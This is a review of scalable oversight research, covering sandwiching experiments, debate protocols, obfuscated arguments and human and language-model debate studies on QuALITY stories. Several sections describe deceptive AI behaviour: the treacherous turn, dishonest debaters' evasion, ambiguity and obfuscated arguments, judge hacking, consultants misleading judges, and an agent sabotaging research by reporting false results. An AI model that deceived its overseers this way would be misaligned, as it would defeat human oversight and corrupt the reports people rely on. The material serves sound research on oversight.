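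The assisted participants were overconfident, however. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those answers were correct. On QuALITY, 88% of the answers at maximum confidence were correct. Some participants had accepted plausible but false claims that they knew too little to check. In the full design, the inner loop ends when the non-experts are convinced, so people this overconfident would often stop it too early.

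Bowman and colleagues also made the task easier by showing participants the correct answer after each question, to help them discover which strategies worked. Real overseers would have to discover this without seeing the correct answers. The feedback seems to have taught participants little, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions.

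A bigger problem for the estimates is that the results exclude one person from each group of five. Without help, the person excluded from the MMLU group scored 84% and the one excluded from the QuALITY group scored 89%. Both did better than the model, whereas sandwiching requires participants who do worse than it. Excluding them was consistent with the design, but it left four people per group and made it harder to see cases in which the assistant didn't help.

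### Conversation and the 2018 methods

Sandwiching tests an oversight method, and in this experiment the method was ordinary conversation. Unlike debate, it had no opponent to expose the assistant's errors. Nobody trained a model on the assisted answers, whereas amplification would distill them into a model and recursive reward modeling would use them to train the next agent. Bowman and colleagues call conversation a trivial baseline and list these three 2018 methods among those that researchers could test in the same way.

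The experiment used human judges, as the 2018 proposals did, and some participants reinvented parts of the proposed methods. Asking the assistant for separate facts is a small version of task decomposition. Resetting it and comparing its answers is a weak kind of cross-examination, though this would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

The proposals also assume an agent that is more capable than its judge, which was only partly true here. On MMLU, the assistant and the average participant each scored 57.2% when working alone. Participants could help by correcting the assistant's reasoning errors. If the assistant had been better than them at every part of the task, they would have had less to contribute, and the main question would have been whether they knew when to believe it. Conversation with one assistant is still a useful baseline, because a debate that does no better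 wouldn't be worth the extra effort.

### Objections to testing at today's gap

The assistant in this experiment was sometimes wrong but had no reason to mislead anyone. A deceptive system could choose the errors its overseers were least likely to notice and keep its story consistent across resets. Bowman and colleagues suggest that debate partly solves this problem for experimenters. A model that has to argue for a wrong answer is under pressure to present the most convincing evidence for it, so even a normally helpful model will behave like a capable deceiver.

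Assigned deception doesn't cover the treacherous turn, the case that worries people most, in which a model behaves well throughout training because it knows it is in training, then causes harm later. Cotra admitted that her projects were not designed to find such behavior, but said that hardly any other tractable research was either. She argued that milder forms of treachery would probably appear first, in models too weak to do catastrophic damage, and that researchers working on sandwiching would have a decent chance of noticing and studying them. This argument depends on the milder forms being visible, and a sandwiching experiment reveals only bad behavior that occurs during the experiment.

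It is also unclear whether a method that works across a small gap in ability would work across a large one. Cotra proposed testing the same tools in several domains, with overseers at several levels of ability. If the tools worked in all of them, she saw no particular reason for them to fail just as models went from slightly worse than the best people to slightly better. This argument is reasonable for that small step, but much weaker for a model far beyond any expert. Bowman and colleagues tested only one group of overseers per question set, so their results can't show how accuracy changes as the gap grows.

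A commenter on Cotra's post was more pessimistic, because people have faced similar problems for centuries. According to the commenter, a business owner who doesn't know the law and a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants still usually write a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in law. Multiple-choice questions avoided this difficulty, because participants only had to pick one of four answers and didn't have to explain to the assistant what a good answer would be.

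Using AI to oversee AI also poses what *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* calls a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Overseers need a trustworthy assistant to train a trustworthy system, but they must first get that assistant. One suggestion in the post is to have people judge a system both with and without AI help, and to deploy it only if they judge it safe both times. This would catch some cases in which the assistant had misled them, but only on tasks where their unaided judgment is somewhat reliable.

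Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, thinks oversight is better treated as a problem of quantity, in which developers have a limited supply of expensive judgments and want to train the best system they can with it. People tend instead to imagine an extremely powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that no human can understand. Shlegeris adds that larger models may learn from fewer examples, in which case developers should perhaps collect far fewer labels than they do now and spend much more on each. For example, 100,000 two-minute judgments take about as much time as 400 judgments that each last a full working day.

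If Shlegeris is right, today's gaps differ from later ones mainly in size, and experimenters should measure how much accuracy a method adds per hour of human work. The five-minute limit on QuALITY created this sort of gap, because anyone with half an hour could have read the story. The MMLU questions fit less well, since another half hour alone with a law question doesn't help someone who has never studied law. Later debate experiments create a gap by hiding a text from the judge or by using a weaker model as the judge. Giving the judge more to read could close only the first kind of gap. A reply to Shlegeris linked theoretical work on debate that covers the purely quantitative case, and other work on the obfuscated arguments that appear once theorists add back some of the other difficulties.

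### Research proposals without an answer key

Sandwiching needs experts who agree. A commenter on Cotra's post thought medical advice was too easy in this respect, because people mostly share the same standards for it. AI safety research is a harder case because much of it concerns the risks of systems that don't exist yet, so the quality of a research plan is largely a matter of judgment.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

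Before the discussions, researchers agreed about which proposal was better only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher had revised after discussion and felt strongly confident about. For the test, Baig and colleagues kept only those judgments, required the two scores to differ by at least two points, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. These filters left 92 pairs. Each pair's label is one researcher's preference, which matched the scores of researchers outside that person's discussion an estimated 77% of the time.

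The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched about 41%. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Fable 5 did better than chance, and only barely.

Some of the models' failures had little to do with research judgment. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they, like the researchers, had been instructed not to. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

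*TASTE*'s labels show how hard the experts' part of sandwiching would be on such a task, although *TASTE* isn't itself a sandwiching experiment because it has no non-experts supervising a model. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose points wherever a researcher was wrong, and nobody could tell from the score that the model's judgment wasn't simply poor. A reader on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. More time would probably have removed some disagreements, such as the 17% that came from misreading a proposal. It would have helped less with the 23% that came from different expectations about, for example, whether a technique would generalize, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

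Models do much better when experiments determine the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design a series of experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, which a separate coding agent carried out. It measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best human expert's result on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was about 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This result is not directly comparable with that of Baig and colleagues, who tested the different skill of judging proposals and did not include Opus 5.5. Even so, the two results make sandwiching awkward to apply in AI research. Experts no longer outperform the best model at designing experiments, though a measured score could replace them as evaluators there. They still do better at judging proposals, but they often disagree with one another.

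## Debates between people and the changes of rules that followed

In 2018, AI systems could not debate usefully in natural language, so people took their place in the first such debates. OpenAI ran these experiments until 2020. The researchers found rules that countered most of the dishonest debaters' tricks, but they found none that countered obfuscated arguments. Most theoretical work on debate since then has been an attempt to solve that problem.

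### A hidden photograph and one pixel

Irving and colleagues built a website where two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it in front of a judge who could not see it. The players could write whatever they liked and draw rectangles on the photograph, which appeared to the judge on a blank background. Each player could also reveal one pixel to the judge during the game. One player was required to lie, because otherwise both might have told the truth.

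Even a single pixel can settle a dispute that is narrow enough. For example, Alice might truthfully say that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob might say that the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob then has to make a claim about a particular spot, and Alice can reveal the pixel there. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge when both players knew the game, but they only played it informally.

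Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell were more cautious about this game in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. A judge could ruin it by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the photograph as possible. The honest player would describe the picture, while the liar would have to invent details quickly. The time limit would expose a human liar but perhaps not an AI, so the honest side's victories might not carry over to debates between AIs. Irving and Askell suggested showing judges finished transcripts to hide signs that a player was struggling.

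They also tried debates between experts on theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. In the first, even the layperson who was present during the debate picked the liar. This judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never corrected the mistake because they didn't know about it. In the second, a judge could ask questions during the debate.

Irving and Askell suspected that debate would improve a judge's verdicts only if the judge was above some threshold. Below it, debaters would learn to exploit the judge's biases, and the verdicts would get worse. Irving and Askell didn't know which side of the threshold people are on.

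### Physics questions at OpenAI

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a more sustained attempt, which OpenAI made in the second half of 2019. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require little calculation but a good grasp of the concepts. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water. The debaters, who included the researchers and hired contractors, understood the physics well. In each debate, one debater honestly defended the correct answer and the other defended a clearly worse one.

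At first the debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with that of workers who had not read a debate. The workers rushed, but the debates were also unreliable with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each one and could talk to the debaters. The team then set a much higher standard, under which judges had to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage that a better liar couldn't remove, so a small average improvement would not have been enough.

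The choice of questions limited what the experiment could test. The team dropped a question about how a slinky behaves because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could explain why. The team thought debate does not have to work when a debater knows something only from observation.

The free-form debates failed mainly because the dishonest debater could avoid saying anything definite. One dishonest debater, asked an awkward question about ice of uneven density, pretended not to understand it and asked a question in return. Over the next year the team added rules against this and other tactics.

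| Dishonest tactic | How it works | Rule against it |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The debater ignores questions and steers away from weak points | Each round continues on a single disputed claim, and the last round decides the debate |
| Misleading framing | Every claim is true, but together they suggest a false conclusion | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Ambiguity | A term changes its meaning depending on which claim is under attack | Cross-examination |
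| Looping | The debater keeps returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | Choosing where to continue costs the debater part of their score |
| Overconfidence | The debater gives a 99.99% probability when 98% is right | A scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes |

Under the rules of early 2020, both debaters simultaneously wrote an argument of two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then objected to each other's claims. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. The next round was about one of the challenged objections, and as a precaution the team let the dishonest debater choose which. The judge mainly had to evaluate the narrow claim left at the end.

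Suppose, as in the table, that claims of a certain kind are true 98% of the time. If the judge prefers whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, a debater who says 99.99% beats an opponent who honestly says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. Under a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater gains only about 0.02 points on the honest one each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. Overconfidence therefore loses the debater an average of about 0.09 points per claim (0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 ≈ −0.09).

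### Cross-examination

Splitting a debate into narrow claims made ambiguity worse, because each claim lost its context. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and its air. The ice alone displaces more water once the air is gone, but the total displacement doesn't change, so nothing spills over. The debater switched to whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack, and explaining the switch to the judge took more text than the rules allowed.

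Cross-examination solves this by letting the opponent question a copy of the debater, saved at the moment the debater made the statement. The copy has no record of which claim the debate later turned to. In this example, the honest debater would ask the copy whether "displacement" includes the air. If it answers no, the spill doesn't follow from the increase. If it answers yes, the claim about sinking is false, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

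Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debaters used substitutes. If an answer surprised the opponent, the players went back to where the term in question first appeared and replayed the debate from there. The team also designed a version in which the answer came from a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. With a language model, an experimenter only has to rerun the model on the earlier text.

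However, the rule may cause trouble in training because it rewards a debater whose copies agree with one another but whose answers the opponent, also a copy, cannot predict. Barnes and colleagues think this game has no equilibrium, which would mean training has no stable point.

### Obfuscated arguments

Elizabeth Barnes ran into the next problem while playing both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was sure they would squirt equally far if no energy was lost, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could argue from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

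Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), concluded that a dishonest debater can often produce such arguments on purpose. An obfuscated argument meets these conditions:

1. Both debaters know that its conclusion is false.
2. It has many steps, only a few of which are wrong, and those few are enough to make the whole argument invalid.
3. Neither debater knows which steps are wrong, and checking steps at random would be unlikely to find one.
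4. The honest debater cannot convince the judge that a flaw in the honest argument, if it had one, would be easier to find.

The last condition matters because, without it, both debaters can make the same claim. A dishonest debater can say that a long, correct argument has a mistake somewhere, just as an honest debater can about a flawed one. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater trusts and the other doesn't, and nearly every step that anyone checks is correct.

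Suppose Alice claims that a number with hundreds of digits is prime, when it is really the product of two secret primes. A computer can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, but would take impossibly long to find its factors. Alice divides the candidates for the smaller factor into two ranges, each equally likely to contain it, and claims that neither range contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these two claims is false, but he has to guess which one to dispute. Alice then splits the disputed range again. After ten splits, the chance that Bob has guessed correctly every time is 1 in 1,024. If he has guessed wrong even once, Alice is defending a true claim and wins. When Irving and colleagues used the same kind of splitting to count primes, Bob always won, because they assumed that he knew the right count for every range.

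Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to defeat a real debate, since an honest debater might persuade the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They also give a recipe that needs no special mathematics. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these must be false. She then supports each of them in the same way, using two more uncertain statements, B and C. The argument now has four steps:

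- Step 1: B ⇒ A
- Step 2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- Step 3: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- Step 4: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The arrow means "if … then". An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Steps 1 and 2 prove A, and steps 3 and 4 prove that A implies F, so the four steps together prove F.

| If A is | and | the false step is |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | Step 1 |
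| False | B is false | Step 2 |
| True | C is true | Step 3 |
| True | C is false | Step 4 |

Someone who doesn't know whether A, B and C are true can only guess, with a one in four chance of being right. Each further level doubles the number of steps, but still only one of them is false.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they had been studying. Honest arguments didn't look much better. The team had partly written out two of them as trees of claims. Each tree was less than half complete but already had about 30 claims, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim for the honest side to win. But the evidence comes from a small group of people and a few questions. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws in the transcripts, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically.

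Another reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was of this suspicious kind. But an expert may recognize such an argument only from experience, having solved enough physics problems to feel that an approach is messy, and a layperson cannot check that feeling.

Iterated amplification has the same weakness. Splitting a question can produce subquestions that the model can't answer, which is the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in debate. The final answer may then be wrong, and an overseer can't always tell without working through the entire tree of subquestions.

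### Writing out the whole argument

A reader of *Debate update* proposed that each debater write a complete argument in advance, so that the opponent could search it for an unsupported statement. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this would work, but only if the whole argument is short enough to write down. In the factoring example, Alice would have to show that each of an astronomical number of candidates is not a factor, so she could never finish.

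Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) developed protocols of this kind in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side's computation need only grow polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially more. The judge needs far less than either. A debater sets out the steps of the argument in a form that people can judge, and the opponent points to a wrong step.

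The drawback is that arguments become long. For example, an AI system that has written a large change to a program must also document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any possible criticism in advance. The original form of debate was attractive because the debaters would have to spell out only the parts they disagreed about.

Lengthening a debate adds much less work for the judge than for the debaters. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the disputed answer comes from a circuit of m logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ m bits, and three more bits for its output and two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰),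 this comes to 23 bits. More generally, debate can settle a problem efficiently exactly when the judge can settle it by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the size of the input.

This makes debate seem to need very little human time, but a person can't judge one step of a scientific argument from 23 bits. They also need to know what the terms mean, which was the difficulty with the iceberg. The result again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it applies only when Bob can find the mistake.

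### Probabilities instead of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) no longer requires Bob to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge directly. Alice earns a reward proportional to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses the same amount if she didn't.

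In the factoring example, Bob assigns zero probability to the claim that the number is prime. He does not know which half of the range contains the factor, so he says that each half has a 50% chance of being free of factors. He then says 75% for each quarter, 87.5% for each eighth, and, after ten splits, 1,023/1,024 for each remaining range. These figures are consistent with one another. Suppose Alice says that Bob's last probability is too low, and the judge checks that range. She is right 1,023 times out of 1,024 but gains only 1/1,024 each time, and the other time she loses 1,023/1,024. Her average gain is therefore zero, whereas under the older rules the same argument won nearly every debate.

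Bob can always find probabilities that Alice cannot reliably fault. The proof constructs them through repeated play against Alice's strategy, correcting any errors she exploits. This takes Bob only moderately more computation than Alice uses, provided each round has few subclaims. The bound on his computation contains the factor 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and over a billion for ten.

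Bob could also misuse his role by giving low probabilities to true claims. An honest Alice can still win, because the available rewards grow each round and a person judges the last one. Eventually either Bob or the judge has to admit the truth, and Alice then gains more than she lost earlier. This requires her argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, an argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε.

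Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and the conclusion is that most did. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favorable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong. If each favorable study has a one-in-four chance of being wrong, the conclusion can fail every time, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion instead required 99 claims to all be true, a single error would overturn it, and ρ would be 99.

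The protocol rejects any conclusion, true or false, that has no stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and they think people should distrust arguments that depend on many imprecise judgments all being right. But it excludes some correct reasoning, probably including long mathematical proofs in which every step matters.

The first version of their main theorem contained an error because it defined stability using conditional probabilities of the subclaims. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

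### Objecting that an argument is too sensitive

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate has two weaknesses. It limits how often a dishonest Alice wins on average over many questions, so she might still win on particular ones. It also has Alice commit to a strategy before Bob finds a reply to it, and Bob has no single strategy that works against every Alice.

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (October 2026) remove both weaknesses for the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, according to a formula, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

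Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, when fewer than half do. She must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding one of those by picking at random. If Alice had claimed a bare majority of 50 papers, a single lie could have created it, and Bob would have had to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol lets him reject that argument as too sensitive.

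If each paper's reliability depends on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, the full argument has 99³, or 970,299, claims at the bottom. Bob's chance of following a lie all the way down in one debate is at least about (1/4)³, or 1/64. Repeating the debate 293 times gives him a 99% chance of exposing Alice at least once. This takes far less work than checking every claim, but the reduction is much smaller than in the 2018 theorem, where a short debate could stand in for an exponentially large argument.

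Honest play is now the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and it works on every individual question. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than a game in which Bob's best reply depends on Alice's strategy. They also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgment is the answers people give. Further progress would need an assumption about how those answers relate to one another, such as which kinds of question people judge well.

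### Judges who make the same mistakes

All these theorems assume that the human judge is correct, at least about the small claims at the end of a debate. Random mistakes are not a serious problem, because several judges can vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but still only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. A debater trained to win can also learn to steer debates toward questions that judges get wrong, so even a rare error may decide many debates.

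Voudouris and colleagues (2026) show that systematic errors of this kind could let dishonest debaters win. They call exploiting such errors judge hacking and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had already listed majority votes as a possible remedy for biased judges.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had people choose between two statements about a little-known scientific development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. About half of the people had started with a false belief about the general topic. Individual accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. The accuracy of juries, which combined several people's votes weighted by confidence, rose from 46% to 65%. That was the best result for human judges, and it is far below the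 90% that Barnes and colleagues had wanted, although the questions and rules were different.

Juries of AI models show the danger of shared errors. The researchers instructed the models to begin with either a true or a false belief. When three copies of one model discussed a debate, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answer 26% of the time, while outnumbered judges who were wrong did so only 18% of the time. In mixed groups, outnumbered judges changed their answer more often when they were wrong than when they were right. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed groups of seven from 58% to 64%, but these groups mixed both models and assigned personas, so it isn't clear which helped.

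Telling judges to rely on better evidence may not be enough either. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) sorted human judges' written explanations by the kind of reasoning they used. Judges who relied on physical or concrete details were more accurate, though the groups were small and some of the stories were harder to judge than others. No type of reasoning protected judges from the bias the experiment was testing.

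### What experiments would have to establish

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and has to defend four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

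1. **The agent has become good at the debate game.** Experiments would have to show that training finds strong strategies, including ones the agent would rarely try by itself. An agent that deliberately avoids some strategies could otherwise look fully trained.
2. **Playing the game well means being mostly honest.** This requires a protocol without obfuscated arguments, so researchers would have to find out whether real research questions have stable arguments. The human judgments, or a model's predictions of them, must also reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that debates actually reach.
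3. **The agent does not become much less honest in use.** The plan is to continue the training during deployment, and experiments would have to show that this keeps up with new kinds of work.
4. **The setting can tolerate some errors.** The training only makes the agent honest most of the time, so no single dishonest answer may be able to cause a catastrophe.

The physics debates are relevant mainly to the second claim. They showed that people can produce obfuscated arguments, but the debaters were not trained by reinforcement learning, and nobody measured how often a research question has a stable argument.

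Experiments with language models have so far drawn on the theory only loosely. Li and colleagues cite three, from 2023 and 2024, and describe them as "inspired by theoretical debate protocols." All three came out before prover-estimator debate, so they did not use its rules. The closest method to prover-estimator debate that Li and colleagues mention is the training of DeepSeekMath-V2, in which one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism, but this method has no estimator and no test for sensitivity.

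Unusually, researchers testing prover-estimator debate could judge without an answer key whether training had succeeded. If the debaters have learned to play well and Alice is answering correctly with stable arguments, her average reward should exceed a known threshold. If it stays below, training has failed or the questions don't have suitable arguments. But the threshold for a debate of depth d is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is only 1/256 when ρ is 4 and d is 3. Single rewards in the last round can be close to 1, so the researchers would need a great many debates to measure such a small average.

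## Debates over a passage the judge cannot read

In the physics debates at OpenAI, judges had to rely on the debaters' claims about how ice or water behaves. Later researchers asked questions about short stories instead, so that debaters could quote the text to support their claims. Researchers first tested debate with language models using this design, and got two negative results before any positive ones.

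### A story in place of a hidden image

The design is adapted from the MNIST game, in which two players saw an image and revealed a few of its pixels to a judge. Irving and colleagues pointed out that such a game works only if the players cannot lie about what they reveal. Two people can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever uncovers it. In the new experiments, a story replaced the image and quotations replaced the pixels. The debaters' advantage over the judge was still that they had more information, not that they reasoned better. But they could now also write arguments in their own words, which were not guaranteed to be true.

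The stories came from QuALITY, the dataset that Bowman and colleagues also used for sandwiching. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it to test whether language models understand long texts. Most of the stories are science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. Writers read a whole story and then wrote questions about it, each with four possible answers. Five people tried each question with 45 seconds to search the story and choose an answer, and others answered after reading all of it. About half of the 6,737 questions counted as hard, meaning that most of the hurried readers got them wrong. The people who read the whole story also marked the most tempting wrong answer, called the best distractor.

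These questions suit debate because the answer is in the story but a quick search usually won't find it. The stories are fiction, so a judge is also unlikely to know the answer beforehand. Experimenters reduced the four options to two, the correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and had someone argue for each.

### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned $0.10 each time a judge accepted their argument for a correct answer and $0.50 if the answer was incorrect, because incorrect answers are harder to defend.

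The 194 judges each had 90 seconds with the whole story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and the rest saw the story, quotations and arguments. Judges who saw quotations could click on one to go to its place in the story. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments, grouped by which readers had found the wrong answer tempting when the dataset was made.

| Wrong answer tempted | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
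|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, but adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. Of the 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them as too misleading. The writers had not seen the opposing arguments, so they could not point out the flaws in them. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate needs this kind of rebuttal.

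*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) therefore added a second round, in which new writers wrote a counter-argument to each existing argument. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some people. The correct answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one named bounty hunters instead. Both original writers had quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The quotation is genuine but fits either answer. A counter-argument then quoted another line, "My masters merely wish to question and examine you", which counts against the bounty hunters.

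This time 16 judges, the better half of a larger group, had five minutes for each judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the counter-arguments as well, but these differences were not significant. When Parrish and colleagues changed the payments so that abstaining paid best unless judges were at least 75% sure, the share of wrong answers after both rounds was about 13% with or without arguments. Poor writing doesn't seem to explain why the arguments didn't help, because two readers who graded a sample of them gave more than 7 out of 10 on average.

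### Skilled human debaters and the consultant

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could no longer open the story and saw only the parts of it that the debaters quoted. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges, and twelve of them were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The two debaters wrote opening statements at the same time, and the judge could then question them for as many rounds as seemed worthwhile. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation, and the software highlighted exact quotations so that the judge knew they were real.

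Judges tried to maximize a score equal to the base-2 logarithm of the probability they assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they prolonged the debate. Before the deduction, a judge who was 90% sure scored −0.15 if right and −3.32 if wrong. A judge who stopped at the beginning and gave each answer a 50% probability scored −1.

A judge who has not read the story can only guess, so almost any help would improve the judge's accuracy. To measure what an opponent adds, Michael and colleagues therefore compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge questions the expert. They assigned the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and doubled the consultant's character limits so that a round could contain as much text as in a debate. They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF because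 a dishonest consultant deliberately tries to mislead the judge.

| Experts | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

Debate between human experts came fairly close to the estimated ceiling of 92.5%, which is below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong official answer. Debate's lead over consultancy was only just significant (p = 0.04). The consultancies also started months after the debates, with a somewhat different mix of people, but the result remained significant after an adjustment for who was judging (p = 0.049).

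Human consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% compared with 3.5%), and their sessions averaged four rounds instead of 2.7. The judges' problem was therefore the consultant's control over which evidence they saw, rather than a shortage of evidence. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence from the consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote it. Average scores were −0.89 for human debate and −1.24 for human consultancy, so a judge would have scored better by giving both answers equal probability at the start than by questioning a human consultant.

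The mistakes in debates look easier to fix. In 46% of them, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence. In 33%, a group that overlaps with the first, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after switching sides, before anyone could respond.

With GPT-4 as the expert, debate and consultancy did about equally well. In debates, 35% of the text GPT-4 quoted was text it had already quoted, compared with 3% for people. Judges chose correctly 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. An opponent can add little when judges already reject most of the wrong answers a consultant argues for.

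### Language models selected for persuasiveness

Khan, Hughes and colleagues obtained a positive result with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds, each writing up to 150 words per round. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified only if it matched exactly, apart from capitalization and punctuation. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations.

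| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| The whole story | at least 89% | 92.5% |

The 89% figure comes from Pang and colleagues' readers, and Khan and colleagues expect that people would do better on their more strictly filtered questions. The 88% and the 60% come from different sets of questions, because a judge would remember a question they had already answered, so the 28-point difference is only approximate. The 21 human judges were more accurate than the models under every method. The models tended to favor longer arguments, changed some verdicts when the two answers swapped places, and sometimes accepted unverified quotations.

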